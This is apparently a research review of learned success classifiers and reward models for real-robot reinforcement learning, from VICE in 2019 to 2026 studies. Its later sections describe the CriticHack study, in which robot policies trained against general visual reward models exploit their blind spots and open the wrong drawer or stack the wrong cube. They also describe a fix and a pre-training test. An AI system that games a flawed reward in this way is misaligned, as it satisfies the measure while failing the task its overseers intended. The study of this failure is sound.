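Each score comes from only ten trials. A policy that succeeds 75 per cent of the time will still get ten out of ten about once in 18 attempts, so a score of 100% doesn't rule out occasional failures. The small number of training runs is a bigger worry. For the real arm, Singh and colleagues report one result per method and task, apparently from a single run each. In simulation, RAQ and VICE varied greatly from run to run, so a zero in the table might reflect an unlucky run. VICE-RAQ's three perfect scores are harder to attribute to luck, especially since it was the most consistent method in simulation.

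Answering takes little time. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, and at that pace 75 answers would take about five minutes. But the queries come every two to five minutes for up to four hours, so somebody has to stay available. The person also has to produce the 80 success images. And someone or something has to put the mug, cloth or book back between attempts, which Singh and colleagues do not count.

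VICE-RAQ also makes no allowance for wrong answers. A mistaken "yes" permanently adds a failure to the success examples, and with only about a hundred examples, one bad image could have some effect on the classifier. Christiano and colleagues allowed for errors by building into their model a 10 per cent chance that a person answers at random.

Singh and colleagues used 50 to 75 queries (25 for the mug) and say that Christiano and colleagues needed roughly a thousand, even in simulation and without images. A thousand is about right for Christiano and colleagues' simulated robots, which learned standard tasks from 700 human comparisons and a backflip from 900, but the Atari games took 5,500. Their programs also needed tens of millions of steps of practice, compared with tens of thousands or fewer on Singh and colleagues' real arm.

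The two settings differ too much for the ratio to measure how good the questions were. Christiano and colleagues gave their programs no examples of success, whereas the Sawyer started each task with 80. Soft actor-critic probably explains much of the gap in practice time, since Christiano and colleagues used on-policy algorithms, partly because they expected these to cope better with a changing reward. The tasks also differed, in that a photograph of the final position can't specify a backflip, because the robot ends up standing, much as it began.

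Singh and colleagues object that comparisons are hard to make early in training, when every attempt is equally bad. Yes-or-no questions have a similar problem, since a long run of early "no" answers changes nothing in VICE-RAQ. With a comparison, a person can at least say which of two failures came closer. In the driving game Enduro, people tended to favour any progress towards overtaking another car, and the program trained on their comparisons played better than one trained with a similar algorithm on the game's real score.

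Singh and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They still consider about 50 queries per run a real burden, and suggest that better estimates of the classifier's uncertainty might reduce it, though their own attempt to use uncertainty had gone badly. The method also has to learn each task from scratch. A robot that has learned to recognise a mug on a coaster needs another 80 images and a new round of questions to learn about a book on a shelf. In the thesis, Singh adds that a still image cannot capture some tasks, such as juggling.

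## How reliable have learned success classifiers proved since 2019?

Learned success classifiers have worked well on narrow tasks where a person also demonstrated the task and corrected the robot. Models meant to judge any task from video have been less reliable, and a 2026 study found that training against them makes robots act on the wrong object more often. Before either development, Levine's group spent two years trying to improve learning from success examples alone.

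### Practising without resets, exploring with doubt

The 2019 robots still had to be reset after every attempt. In *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020) tried to remove this requirement. They ran VICE without resets on a simulated three-fingered hand that had to move an object to a set position. The policy made no progress when its input was camera images. When given the object's position instead, it brought the object to the goal but then stayed there, so it got little practice at anything else and did badly from other starting positions.

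Their system, R3L, alternates between two policies. One tries to reach the goal, using a reward from VICE. The other is rewarded for reaching unfamiliar states, which rearranges the scene so that the first policy starts from somewhere new. In tests with a real robotic hand, a person supplied the success images and then left the robot alone with a valve for 17 hours and with abacus beads for 5 hours. The hand then succeeded from nearly all starting positions, whereas VICE alone failed from most of them.

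However, VICE's learned reward needed about 700,000 samples on the simulated task with resets and the object's position as input, while a hand-written reward that used the object's true position needed about 200,000.

One reason for slow learning is an overconfident classifier. Early in training it can easily separate the success examples from everything the robot has done, so it may rate all the robot's states near zero, including the promising ones. *MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) replaced it with a classifier that stays uncertain about unfamiliar states. The method scores a state using two copies of the classifier, one trained with that state labelled as a success and the other with it labelled as a failure. It then compares how much probability each copy gives to the label it was trained on. If the state is unlike anything in the data, both copies can fit their labels, and the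 score is near 0.5. If the state resembles many known failures, the copy trained to call it a success cannot fit that label, and the score is low.

In the simplest case, where the classifier learns about each state separately, the score is

(G + 1) / (N + G + 2)

where G counts how often the state appears among the success examples and N counts the policy's visits. A state that appears in neither gets 1/2. After 98 fruitless visits it gets 0.01, so the reward keeps pushing the robot towards places it has not tried. A neural network also generalises between states, which favours unfamiliar states that look like success over those that don't. Training two copies for every state would take far too long, so MURAL prepares a network from which a single training step approximates each copy.

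MURAL outperformed VICE on all seven tasks, including two mazes and three tasks with a Sawyer arm, but all were simulated. It also does roughly the opposite of Levine's 2020 suggestion to penalise improbable states. Under MURAL, the pushing arm's odd pose would earn a moderate reward until the arm had tried it often enough. That is a reasonable way to explore in a simulator, but perhaps less suitable for a real arm that could break something nearby.

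Benjamin Eysenbach, Levine and Ruslan Salakhutdinov removed the separate reward in *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (2021). VICE needs both a classifier and a critic, while their method, recursive classification of examples, trains one classifier to estimate whether success will later follow from a given state and action. The success examples are its positives. The training label for an ordinary step depends on the classifier's own estimate for the next step, so estimates of success spread backwards from the examples. In their experiments, the method outperformed those that learn an explicit reward function.

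### Frozen classifiers on real robots

By 2024 the group had returned to simpler methods than VICE. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024) released *SERL*, a software library for training real robots that lets the user choose a hand-written reward, an ordinary success classifier or VICE. None of the three main tasks in their experiments used VICE. They wrote the reward by hand for inserting a component into a circuit board, and used an ordinary classifier for routing a cable and for moving an object between bins. Each task started from 20 demonstrations, and the trained policies succeeded in all 100 trials. Training took 20 minutes for the circuit board, 31 for the cable and 105 for the bins, where the robot learned one policy to move the object and another to bring it back.

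Its successor, HIL-SERL, shows more clearly what the classifier contributes. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), an operator drives the robot by remote control to collect about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. The operator may add more images if the classifier makes mistakes. The classifier usually ends up more than 95 per cent accurate on test images, and then supplies a reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else. The operator also records 20 to 30 demonstrations and, on most tasks, takes over with a hand-held controller when the robot gets stuck.

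HIL-SERL reached 100 per cent success on every task, including inserting a memory card, fitting a car dashboard panel and threading a timing belt over two pulleys. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and the timing belt took 6. But on the three tasks where Luo and colleagues removed both the human demonstrations and the corrections, the robot never succeeded. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, it succeeded in 48 per cent of trials at inserting the memory card, none at fitting the dashboard panel and all at flipping an object in a pan. The classifier detects whether the robot has finished, but on the harder tasks the robot still needs human help to learn the method, whereas the hope in 2019 was that it would discover the method for itself.

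Human help probably explains much of why frozen classifiers worked here after failing on all three of the real tasks in 2019, because demonstrations and corrections keep the robot near states that the classifier has seen. Since the reward is only 0 or 1, the robot also isn't drawn towards strange states that score only slightly better than their neighbours. An operator also watches the robot. The HIL-SERL experiments varied the human help but not the classifier, so they can't separate these explanations.

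An accuracy of 95 per cent would be worrying if the errors fell at random. Even if a classifier wrongly reported success on only 1 per cent of failure images, it would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one false success over 100 such images. Real errors cluster in images that look alike, so the risk depends on whether the robot encounters those images.

In *PAKT*, Johannsmeier and Narang (2026) of NVIDIA trained success classifiers for four insertion tasks. Their system lets an operator guide the robot arm by hand. For each task they collected about 1,500 positive and 3,000 negative images, deliberately including near misses such as a part halfway in, a part seated crookedly, or a memory card touching the wrong slot. The classifier counts a state as a success only if its score exceeds 0.85, and it stays frozen while the policy trains. The finished policies succeeded in 98 to 100 of 100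 trials per task.

Their reproduction of HIL-SERL did worse on two of the tasks, with 88 per cent on the memory card and 85 per cent on a busbar, a metal strip that carries current. Replacing only the software that turns the policy's commands into motion raised these to 99 and 98 per cent, so the shortfall there was probably not the classifier's fault. (One operator did all the demonstrations and corrections, and only the memory-card result rests on more than one training run.)

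Collecting a complete set of negative examples looked hopeless for the pouring robot, but a person can collect one that is close enough to complete when the task is inserting a card into a slot and the robot has two cameras fixed to its wrist.

### When the classifier keeps learning

A frozen classifier can fail if anything, such as the lighting, changes after the operator takes the pictures. In *EvoHIL*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) updated the classifier while training robots on six real tasks under changed lighting. The operator confirms successes during training, and each confirmed image becomes a positive example. Every other image provisionally counts as a failure, even if the classifier rated it a success, so a confident mistake cannot become a positive example and reinforce itself.

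The rule resembles VICE-RAQ's and has a similar weakness, since a success that the operator forgets to confirm is recorded as a failure. EvoHIL adds some protection against bad updates. It adopts a new version of the classifier only if that version does well enough on held-out images, and it rewards an unconfirmed success only after several high scores in a row. After the lighting changed, the updated classifier's outputs came to match the operator's confirmations again, while a frozen classifier's still matched them poorly. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this measures agreement with the confirmations, which is not quite the same as being right about the task.

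Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a better-controlled comparison in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*. Their reward model uses recent camera images and a task description to estimate the probability that the attempt will eventually succeed. The only label is the attempt's final outcome. For earlier moments, the training target is the model's own estimate one step later, much as in recursive classification of examples.

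A real-robot experiment compared a reward model updated between rounds of practice with a fixed one trained on the same accumulated recordings, using the same amount of policy training. Updating raised the overall success rate by 8 to 12 percentage points, and by 15 to 20 points in conditions unlike those in training. This is fairly strong evidence that a reward model should change along with the policy, but updating it requires someone or something to label the outcome of every attempt.

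Levine's company, Physical Intelligence, also starts from outcomes. In its 2025 work on π*0.6, a model that learns from its own practice, it labels each attempt as a success or failure. The reward subtracts 1 for every step until the robot succeeds and imposes a large penalty if it fails. A second network learns from these totals to estimate how far an attempt is from success, but the label still determines whether the attempt succeeded. Wu and colleagues tried the same reward formula on a set of long simulated tasks, where it raised success by 2.2 points, compared with 10.8 for their learned reward. They used a different training algorithm from the company's, so their result tests the formula, not the whole method.

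### Reward models for any task

All of these classifiers need new data for each task or setting. General visual reward models are supposed to avoid that. Two of them, RoboReward, which Levine co-wrote, and Robometer, appeared in 2026. Each scores an attempt using images of it and a written instruction. RoboReward gives a grade from 1 to 5, while Robometer estimates progress and the probability of success. Robometer's training includes comparisons between recordings.

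In principle, a user could type "open the middle drawer" and start training. But Wu and colleagues found that Robometer, used as supplied, hardly distinguished successful from failed attempts on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks. It got 0.03 on a scale where 0 means no relation between score and outcome. Further training on those tasks raised this to 0.85.

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), a separate group from the one behind HIL-SERL, examined what happens when a robot trains against such a model. A simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They counted an attempt as a wrong-object failure if the arm pulled the upper drawer out at least about 20 millimetres further and did not complete the task. The simulator recorded the actual outcome independently of the reward.

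The initial policy succeeded in 17.2 per cent of attempts and had wrong-object failures in 14.1 per cent. The table shows the change in each rate, in percentage points, after training with different rewards. The true signal is the simulator's measure of task completion.

| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |

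Training against Robometer raised the success rate, but that figure alone hid how often the arm also opened the wrong drawer. The share of all attempts in which it opened the upper drawer, the wrong one, rose by 15.7 points. Wrong-object failures account for 10.9 of those points, so the other 4.8, nearly half of the improvement in the success rate, must be successes in which the arm opened both drawers.

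The policies behaved similarly on a real arm. After Robometer training, success rose from the initial policy's 10.8 per cent to 17.5 per cent, but wrong-object failures also rose, from 8.3 to 24.2 per cent. Training with the true signal gave 20.0 per cent success and 10.0 per cent wrong-object failures.

### Why the usual checks missed it

Before training, Robometer had looked accurate, with an AUROC of 0.850 on the initial policy's attempts. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Robometer's AUROC was only 0.539 when successes were compared with wrong-object failures alone.

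Wrong-object failures made up about 17 per cent of all failures, and Robometer ranked successes above them about 54 per cent of the time. In most of the other failures the arm achieved very little, and Robometer ranked successes above those about 91 per cent of the time. The overall figure is the weighted average, 0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91, or roughly 0.85, which obscures the weak performance on wrong-object failures. Robometer seems to recognise that a drawer has opened but not which one. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, it still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle one.

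Their explanation of the training result uses a standard formula for training that maximises the average reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for departing from the initial policy. Under the ideal policy, the probability of each attempt is its initial probability times exp(r/β), where r is the attempt's reward, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Under mild training, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts.

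Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all attempts together, which implies about 0.18 for the remaining failures. As an illustration, if β = 0.5 and every attempt gets the average score for its kind, the formula raises successes from 17 to 30 per cent of attempts and wrong-object failures from 14 to 23 per cent. The trained policies ended at about 27 and 25 per cent, respectively. Opening the wrong drawer could become more common without scoring higher than opening the right one, because it only had to score higher than the arm's usual failures.

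This suggests a test before training, in which the initial policy makes a few hundred attempts and researchers label the outcomes, then check whether wrong-object failures score higher than the attempts they would replace. The prediction was correct in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues tried it, and in seven they made it beforehand. In one study, the arm had to stack a red cube on a block with a similar cube nearby. They predicted trouble in only one of three arrangements, and there the share of wrong-cube stacks rose from 20 to 69 per cent. In the other two it fell to zero.

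Their fix needs no labels. After each simulated attempt, the program puts every object that the instruction does not mention back where it started, renders the images again and scores them with Robometer. An arm that opened the upper drawer by mistake now appears to have done nothing, and the average score for wrong-object failures drops from 0.61 to 0.19. Training on the new scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9. On the real arm, policies trained this way had wrong-object failures in 10.8 per cent of trials. The fix does need a simulator during training, because objects in real photographs cannot be moved back so easily. A cruder rule, which gave no reward whenever another object moved, failed because successful attempts often nudge the other drawers.

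### Would retraining have caught the wrong drawer?

VICE would label images of the opened upper drawer as failures because the policy had produced them. If the user's success examples all showed the middle drawer open and the upper one undisturbed, the classifier could learn the difference from the images alone, without using the instruction. If each training batch contained equal numbers of success examples and final images from the policy, and 17 per cent of attempts succeeded, the best classifier would score a success at 1/1.17, or about 0.85, and the wrong drawer near 0.

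*CriticHack* doesn't test this, because its reward models stayed frozen throughout. The closest evidence comes from a success classifier that Luo and colleagues trained on the simulator's outcome labels for this task. It gave wrong-object failures below-average scores, and training against it raised success without making those failures more common. But it learned from correct labels for both successes and failures, which VICE does not have. Wu and colleagues' updated reward model also had outcome labels, and they did not count wrong-object errors separately.

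Retraining therefore looks promising for this kind of mistake, with two reservations. The success examples have to show the upper drawer undisturbed, or the classifier won't learn that it matters. And a classifier trained on pictures of one cabinet is no longer a general reward model, so the user must again take photographs for every task.
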